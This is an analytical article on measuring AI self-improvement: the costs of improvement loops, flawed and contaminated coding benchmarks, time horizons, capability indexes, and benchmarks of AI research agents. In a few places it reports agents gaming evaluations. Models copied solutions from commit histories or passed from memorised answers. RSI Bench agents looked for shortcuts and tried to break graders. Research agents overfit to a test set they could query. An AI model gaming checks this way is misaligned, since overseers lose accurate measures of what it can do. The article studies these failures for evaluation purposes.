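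Loops need repeated tests to tell gains from noise, but some of these tests couldn't have affected the outcome. In one round, Meta-Harness used about 604,000 tokens testing a candidate it could not accept, because the current harness had already scored 100% on the test tasks and a new one had to score strictly higher. In one EvoSkill round, the system used 58 million tokens retesting old skills and making two extra attempts. Both attempts succeeded, so it had no failure to learn from and proposed nothing.

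Zhang and colleagues also tracked whether any later task used what the tokens had produced. Excluding SRN, the share of the tax spent on harnesses, skills or memories that no later task used ranged from 23.7% for RRSI to 63.6% for ReasoningBank. Tokens spent testing and rejecting a harmful edit count as unused, so this share doesn't directly measure waste. Use doesn't prove a benefit either, since all of SRN's tax counts as used simply because the agent reads the note before every later task.

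### When an update pays for itself

Suppose an update costs C to find. On each later task that uses it, it saves s and raises the chance of success by Δp, and a success is worth v. The update breaks even after

n = C / (s + vΔp)

such tasks. If the number of remaining tasks is smaller than n, the update is a net loss. Tasks that arrive while the system is still building the update don't count, which is why Wei and colleagues derive a latest time at which starting one still makes sense.

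*SkillMOO* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) searched for better sets of skills for a coding agent. For one task, repairing a broken software build, the search cost $2.27 and reduced the cost of a run from $1.61 to $1.10. At a saving of $0.51 per run, the search pays for itself on the fifth run. Across 12 tasks, the break-even point ranged from 5 to 682 runs, with a median of 45.

The break-even figure of 682 runs comes from a search that cost $13.73 and saved about two cents a run. Ten runs are too few to distinguish that saving from zero, because the cost of a single run had a standard deviation of 42 cents. But the pass rate on the same task rose from 0% to 42%. If a success is worth a dollar, the search pays for itself after about 32 runs. The value of a success often matters more than the saving, and it is usually harder to estimate.

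Short experiments can make a worthwhile search for improvements look wasteful. *QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026) searched for better ways for a team of agents to share information. The search used 5.5 million tokens, and its result took about 150 to 505 tasks to save that many compared with standard arrangements. Both streams in the RSI tax study would have ended before then. Spread over 10,000 tasks, the search would add less than 1% to the tokens used for each. The repository stream was especially unfavourable to updates that used many tokens, because the last update for each repository came after task 12 of 15 and could help with only three more.

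A longer stream wouldn't help a system that keeps searching at the same rate, though. On the stream in the table, Meta-Harness updated every four tasks, and each update used an average of 26 million tokens, about as many as 13 tasks. Even if the updates had cut token use on tasks to zero, they would have saved four tasks' worth of tokens for every 13 used. Only higher accuracy could justify the updates. If Meta-Harness had stopped searching at the end of the stream and kept its small advantage over SRN in tokens per task, it would have needed about 1,600 more tasks to catch up in total tokens.

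Updates recover their cost fastest when they let a much cheaper model do the work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), 23 rounds of harness changes let a small model match a leading model on a budget-approval task at 8% of the cost.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

A loop that breaks even is still a poor use of money if the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared improving a harness with retrying each task. It tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, allowing five attempts per task under either approach. The starting harness averaged 68.2% with one attempt. Letting the model choose the best of five answers gave 72.3%, while using the five attempts for rounds of harness changes gave 67.4%.

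A team has to make repeated attempts on every new task but only has to find a better harness once, so harness changes could be the better option in the long run if they carried over to new tasks. They didn't carry over in a separate test on 34 held-out tasks, where the average stayed at 63.2%.

The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 adapt its harness to each game raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 within the same limit on actions. These games give detailed feedback, and the agents wrote tools suited to each game. On the command-line tasks, a basic harness was enough for most of the problems the models could solve.

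Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, found much the same with agents that use websites. A plain agent with the same token budget matched or beat three memory and skill methods overall. The results also depend on the model. In *AgentStream* (2026), ReasoningBank improved results by 2.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro while cutting the cost to 64% of the baseline. With GPT-5.4, only one method improved results, and it cost 577% of the baseline.

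### How a loop wastes its budget

A loop can also waste money within a single long task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopArena*, tested how well one model, the controller, can direct a separate coding agent, the worker. After each round of work, the controller reads a progress report and decides whether the worker should continue, check something or stop. It can't inspect the code itself. The researchers describe several ways this can go wrong: the loop may trust an out-of-date note, skip a necessary check, spend its budget on the wrong problem or stop before the work is ready. They don't count how often each mistake happens, but they do measure the overall success and cost on 80 full tasks, with three runs of each:

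| Guidance for the worker | Success rate | Cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 27.5% | $2.61 |
| The original goal, repeated each round | 31.3% | $9.47 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.8% | $11.58 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.2% | $11.97 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.2% | $12.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | $20.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3% | $32.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | $34.68 |

The costs use list prices without discounts for repeated input, so real bills would probably be lower. Guidance from GLM 5.2 produced worse results than no guidance and more than quadrupled the cost. DeepSeek's own calls as the controller cost only 15 cents per run, but having the worker follow its instructions cost over $30.

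Running the worker three times without guidance matched the best result at a lower cost. It solved 29 of the 80 tasks (36.3%) at least once, for a total of $7.83 per task instead of $34.68. However, a user would need a reliable way to tell which attempt had succeeded.

Guidance helped more on the long projects from LoopsBench than on tasks from another benchmark, BeyondSWE. On LoopsBench, repeating the goal was enough to raise the number of successful runs from 40 to 53 out of 90, perhaps because the unguided worker had often stopped too early. On BeyondSWE, the worker succeeded in 21 of 87 runs without guidance and 22 with the best controller, so paying for a controller there brought almost no improvement.

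Running a loop for too long can make its output worse. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a loop repeatedly checked and rewrote an agent's answer. The share of valid answers rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds. The researchers then introduced a mismatched prompt, and by round six the share had fallen to 12%. In a separate test on school maths problems, five rounds of rewriting reduced the share of valid answers from 73% to 10%, even with a fairly accurate checker. Saving every earlier version limits this damage only if the checker can identify the best one.

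## What a worn-out or faulty benchmark can still show

Checking whether a new version of an agent beats the old one requires a benchmark that can still distinguish them. Benchmarks lose this ability in several ways. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score too close to the maximum to be ranked reliably. It is contaminated when a model was trained on the tasks or their solutions, so it may pass from memory. Faulty tests can reject correct work, which hides progress, or accept bad work, which creates the appearance of progress.

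These problems also interact. A test that rejects correct answers should keep every score below 100%, but a model that has memorized the expected answer will pass it anyway.

### What two points near the ceiling can mean

Suppose one model solves 470 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (94%) and its successor solves 480 (96%). Suppose also that 25 tasks have tests that demand a detail the task description never mentions, such as a particular function name. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess those details would solve the other 475 tasks (95%). The successor solved five more than that, so it must have guessed or memorized the missing details in at least five of the faulty tasks.

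The totals don't show where the ten extra passes came from. The old model may have solved 450 sound tasks and the new one 460, with both passing 20 faulty ones. Or both may have solved 460 sound tasks while the new one passed ten more faulty ones, in which case it is no better at programming. The gain could also be luck, because the standard error of the difference between two single runs at these scores can be as high as 1.4 points.

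A small rise near the ceiling can also hide a large improvement. If every task is solvable, going from 94% to 96% cuts failures by a third. If 3% of the tasks are impossible, the same rise cuts failures on the solvable tasks by two-thirds, from 3% to 1% of all tasks. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how many tasks are impossible, and nobody may have counted them.

A saturated benchmark is still good at detecting when an edit makes an agent worse. If an agent's score on a 500-task benchmark drops from 96% to 88% after an edit, it has lost 40 tasks, far too many to blame on chance. An improvement loop can therefore keep running an old benchmark to catch damage long after the benchmark has stopped being useful for measuring gains.

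### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three experts checking each problem. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

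The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution with a different name would crash the test.
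- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit also left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where one would expect to find most of the tests that accept bad work.

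OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework involved, had added the parameter around version 4.1, so the model was drawing on knowledge of the later code.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, adjusting its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited the task's description and the exact fix. GPT-5 had seen the solutions and could have leaked them, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit proves contamination but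 doesn't show how much it raised scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, but scores kept rising. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Three tasks separate first place from second, and one separates second from third. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated.

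The leader failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those tasks may have been easier than the reviewers thought, since a strong model can sometimes guess a function name from the conventions in nearby code. It had probably memorized the solutions to others. The score doesn't show how many tasks were in each group.

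The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and puts its error rate at 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. That is lower than OpenAI's count but larger than the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI also describes several differences in how people run the test. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't run reliably on its systems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. When Epoch AI upgraded its agent setup in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Its default chart now shows only results from the new setup, so that gains from the upgrade aren't mistaken for better models.

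One of the benchmark's creators defended it in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. He agreed that it was saturated, with scores by then at 93.9%, but pointed out that models below that level still had room to improve. That seems right for a small model going from 50% to 60%, a gain much too large for a few faulty tests to explain, though contamination could still explain some of it.

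### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, as the replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter in this audit flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one before a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

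If the engineers were right, 65.9% of the tasks were sound and another 9.4% had tests that were too easy to pass. These total 75.3%, so at least five points of the leading model's score must have come from tasks with other faults, such as misleading prompts or overly strict tests.

Models could also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all commit history after the original bug report and blocking network access.

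### Patches that pass but wouldn't be merged

A patch can pass a sound test and still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real contributions. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

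Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model that solves 34% of tasks with patches that pass review gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment. That gap and the number of patches that passed the tests imply that maintainers would have merged about 37% of the passing AI patches, a little over half the rate for human patches.

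METR calculated its margins of error as if the 68% were exact, although it comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true figure were two standard errors lower or higher, the adjusted gap would be about 17 or 30 points. So the gap is real, but METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in its size.

The maintainers also gave their main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix changed between models:

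- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 had few extra patches accepted, but many tasks that its predecessor had failed outright now had working solutions with poor code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code.
- GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

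A single pass rate combines all these changes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the automated score rose much faster than the number of patches a project could use, though the underlying work also improved.

The comparison is harsh on the models because they had one attempt, while human contributors usually get feedback and revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches. But the study was also lenient, since reviewers were told to ignore missing tests. The reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline.

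METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). None of these models is recent, so the size of today's gap is unknown.

A team can adapt this method to its own loop by asking maintainers to review a random sample of the edits the loop kept, mixed with older human changes. Without the human changes, the team might mistake a 60% acceptance rate for a serious problem when it is normal for those reviewers.

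### FrontierCode grades the merge decision

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

For every task, the maintainer lists blockers, which are faults that would prevent a merge, and less serious points about quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The grading combines several kinds of check:

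- Hidden tests check whether the solution works and whether it breaks anything else. For some open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and structure the agent chose, so a correct solution doesn't fail because of a function name.
- The agent's own tests run against the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes before the bug is fixed can't be detecting the bug.
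- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model judges readability and adherence to the project's conventions.

Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author checks for both kinds of faulty test by submitting a deliberately wrong solution to see whether it passes, then an unusual but valid one to see whether the grader rejects it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere they describe the 81% as a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro alone.

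Strict criteria can make it hard to say what counts as correct work. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker and scored zero. The maintainer objected that the lines of a warning would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output. That is a reasonable objection, but another maintainer might have merged the code and fixed it later.

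Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers than the original. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding a second copy of a bug when the prompt mentions only one.

The new version separates models much more clearly. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 ranged from 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on both. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model could clear every blocker in every task and still score below 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts cleared all the blockers.

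A wider spread doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate, and outsiders have little way to check because Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found faults in the merged code. The benchmark's standard may therefore be higher than the one maintainers apply. A higher standard leaves more room for improvement, but makes it harder to estimate from a score what share of real contributions a project would accept.

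### Time horizons and their upper limit

METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and their typical time when they succeed becomes its length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

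Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance, on average, at tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually finishes much faster, and its chance of success differs from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

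The measure can outlast an ordinary pass rate because METR can add longer tasks to the same scale. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, the suite had too few long tasks to measure an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR put the model at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so there was little data to show where the model's success rate fell below half.

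The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. Horizons had been doubling roughly every four months, so the two ends were nearly 11 months of progress apart. METR could tell that the model was well ahead of its predecessors but not how far ahead, and it now describes measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

Near the limit, the choice of statistical method also matters more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

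The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. But METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. This would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could distort the growth rate, but testing for it requires data that METR hasn't released.

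Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then grows steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

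METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on more open-ended work, with worse results. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The longer tasks therefore solved the problem of the upper limit, but a horizon based on automatically checkable tasks still may not apply to work that requires judgement.

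### One scale for many benchmarks

Another way to deal with saturation is to combine benchmarks of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. It models the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Fitting the index means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

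Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1. Four successive models would then get these scores:

| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The last improvement adds about one point on the easy benchmark and 15 on the hard one, so only the hard one still separates the best models. The easy one remains useful because it separates the older models. The model with ability 2 links the two benchmarks because it gets an informative score on both, so the index can compare the first and last models even if no single benchmark measures both well.

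This only works if new, harder benchmarks keep being added before the old ones saturate. Under this formula, a small gain in ability raises a 97% score only about a ninth as much as a 50% score. If every benchmark in the index were near its ceiling, a few lucky answers could greatly change the estimated ability.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because shifting every ability and difficulty by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI originally fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but calling it 7% more capable than GPT-5 would be meaningless. Comparing growth over different periods makes more sense, and Anthropic does this for its own models with an internal version of the scale, AECI.

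The index doesn't correct for faulty tests. Its formula assumes that a sufficiently able model will approach 100%, which isn't true if some tests reject correct work. With a slope of 1, a rise from 94% to 96% implies an ability gain of 0.43. If 3% of the tasks were impossible, the same rise would imply a gain of 1.12. Including other benchmarks reduces this error but can't remove it.

Rating models with a single ability number also requires assuming that they are better or worse in much the same way across all tasks. If one model is best at programming and another at biology, their ranking depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes. The choice of benchmarks can also bias the index, because developers often publish the results that make their models look good and researchers build more tests for skills that are easy to grade. An index made mostly from easily graded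 tests could rise quickly even if models hardly improved at the kind of judgement METR's open-ended tasks require.

The index is also reliable only if developers haven't tuned their models specifically to its benchmarks. If a company trains on tasks that closely resemble one benchmark, that score will rise more than the model's general ability. Tuning to a single benchmark is fairly easy to spot, because the score will be well above what the model's other results predict. But if the company tunes for most of the benchmarks at once, the scores will be consistent with one another, and the whole increase will be counted as ability.

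## Grading agents that do AI research

General capability scores don't show whether a model can do research, so several groups now give agents research problems and grade the results. An automatic grader can score any work that ends in a number, such as a model's accuracy, and can easily repeat the test. Experts have to grade judgments that don't produce a number, such as which question matters or what a failed experiment means, and a careful review takes days.

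### Improving a baseline against a hidden test

Scale AI, a company that builds training data and evaluations for AI developers, released RSI Bench on 2 December 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. The tasks cover ten areas, from choosing training data to making a finished model run faster.

In each task, the agent gets code, data, a working baseline and a validation script that it can run as often as it likes. It has up to 12 H100-hours, meaning 12 hours on one H100 GPU or the equivalent. When it stops or time runs out, the grader copies only the submission into a clean environment and tests it on hidden data. The score is the share of the gap closed between the baseline and a perfect result:

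(submission − baseline) / (perfect − baseline).

On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems. An agent that solves 74% has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11) = 63/89, or 71%, of the gap between the baseline and 100%. Work worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100%, and an invalid submission gets zero.

Thirteen models each attempted every task three times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

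Each average comes from 135 attempts. If attempts at the same task had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 could then easily be luck, but its 4.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, released within about a month of it, probably would not be.

Before a task enters the benchmark, it has to pass eight checks:

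1. Reviewers confirm that the proposal leaves room for improvement and has a realistic budget.
2. Automated checks and a reviewing model look for faults in the task's files.
3. A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
4. Repeated runs of the baseline measure its average and spread on the hidden test.
5. Agents try to break the grader, and any exploit that works counts as a defect to fix.
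6. Four leading agents attempt the task three times each under the real budget.
7. A model reads the record of every trial for rule-breaking.
8. Two Scale researchers confirm that the task is clear, still hard for leading models and able to separate weaker models from stronger ones.

These checks address most of the faults that have spoiled other benchmarks, including noisy baselines and graders that agents can exploit. But requiring tasks to be hard for leading models also lowers the average score. Scale would presumably reject a proposed task if agents could already close 90% of the gap, so the 29.7% average covers problems chosen partly because agents do badly on them. The average over everything an AI researcher does could be higher.

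### Whether the score shows that RSI isn't here yet

Yi and Gosai conclude from these results that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They reason that it would at least require agents to be proficient at such tasks, and that agents closing under a third of the gap are well short of proficient.

But a perfect score may be impossible, as they acknowledge for some tasks. A language model, for example, can't get its loss (a measure of prediction error) down to zero, because text isn't perfectly predictable. Suppose a pre-training baseline has a loss of 3.0 and the best result anyone could get in 12 H100-hours is 2.7. If the scale treats zero loss as perfect, a flawless researcher would score 10%, and a score of 6.2% would be more than half of what was possible.

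A similar benchmark shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. In Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, one task is to improve a program that trains a small language model, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. The starting program gets 1.3699, a published human result from 2019 is 0.85, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.8232. Vals AI puts the theoretical best at 0.6 and uses a logarithmic scale on which the human result counts as 50%. The first two rows below apply Scale's formula to the same results:

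| Scale | Published human result | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scale's formula, perfect = 0 | 38% | 40% |
| Scale's formula, perfect = 0.6 | 68% | 71% |
| Vals AI's own scale | 50% | 54% |

An agent that beat the published result could score 40% or 71%, depending on what the benchmark's designers considered perfect. The human result is old and came from a different setup, so Fable 5.2 hasn't been shown to beat today's researchers, though a score of 30% or 40% doesn't rule that out.

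The two benchmarks also differ on which work agents find hard. Scale found real progress on infrastructure and post-training (the later stage that teaches a model particular skills and behaviour), but almost none on pre-training. At Vals AI, all 27 models improved the language-model training program, but only seven submitted a better model in the post-training task. One of those seven, Claude Fable 5.1, rejected both versions it had trained and submitted the original weights with better instructions. With so few tasks of each kind, the choice of tasks and baselines can easily determine which skill looks weakest.

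Agents' scores are easier to interpret when people attempt the same tasks. In 2024, METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) gave seven research-engineering problems to 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. Agents using the leading models of the time worked under the same conditions. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours.

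For the longer budgets, however, Wijk and colleagues took the best result from several separate attempts, so nobody spent 32 hours on one problem. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but most of these barely improved on the starting point. The models tested are long out of date. The design still has an advantage over RSI Bench, because comparing an agent with an expert given the same eight hours is informative even if nobody knows the best possible score.

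The compute budget also affects which skills a benchmark tests. OpenRSI, a project to build a larger benchmark, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, roughly 480 to 1,740 times Scale's limit. An agent with a small budget can recover from a bad idea by trying another, but when one run takes 20,000 H100-hours, much of the skill is in deciding whether to start it.

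Scale's conclusion may well be right, but the agents' behavior is better evidence for it than their average score. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts, which are failures whatever the highest achievable score is. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish recursive improvement, since the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent's improvements make the next agent a better researcher.

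*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the top-scoring model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first it has deployed externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This classification doesn't contradict Scale, though it sounds more alarming. OpenAI uses the threshold to decide what safeguards a model needs, and a model could meet it without being able to develop its successor alone.

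### A composite with unpublished weights

OpenAI also has a single score for this kind of ability, the RSI Index. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and 41.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Four other self-improvement evaluations appear beside the index:

| Evaluation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
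| Debugging research systems | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing GPU kernels | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| Post-training another model | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| Plain average of the four | 47.3% | 45.8% | 26.1% | 30.2% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

Luna, the smallest model, does worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four evaluations and only slightly better on debugging, yet its index is a little higher. No single set of weights on these four results reproduces the index for all four models. The index must therefore include other tests or combine the scores in some other way.

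Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published its full task set, weights or formula, so 57.9% is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. The 16-point rise probably reflects better performance on OpenAI's tasks, but outsiders can't tell which abilities drove it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the whole GPT-5.6 family below the company's High threshold. METR (2026) likewise did not expect Sol to enable fully automated AI R&D.

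OpenAI's best-known example from that launch was also more modest than it sounded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a brief prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the GPUs and started the training. An OpenAI employee later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it, saving what might have been an extra two weeks of work for two staff researchers. This was valuable engineering, but it didn't require a new idea about training.

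### An open problem with a numerical score

Anthropic tested whether agents could find new ideas by having them work on the unsolved problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. People may face a larger version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies was better. The metric was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

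PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

The second score in the denominator is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student reaches 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. This avoids the ceiling problem in RSI Bench, because a real model has already reached the score that counts as 1.

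Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The result is impressive, but the people and the agents didn't put in equal effort. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent their own. A closer comparison would give human researchers the same freedom and several months to test new ideas.

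People also contributed to the agents' success. They chose the problem, built the metric and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Assigning the directions took little human time, but in a comparison without them, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. They also improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

### Reward hacking and transfer

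The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set. Some of the 0.97 PGR may therefore come from overfitting.

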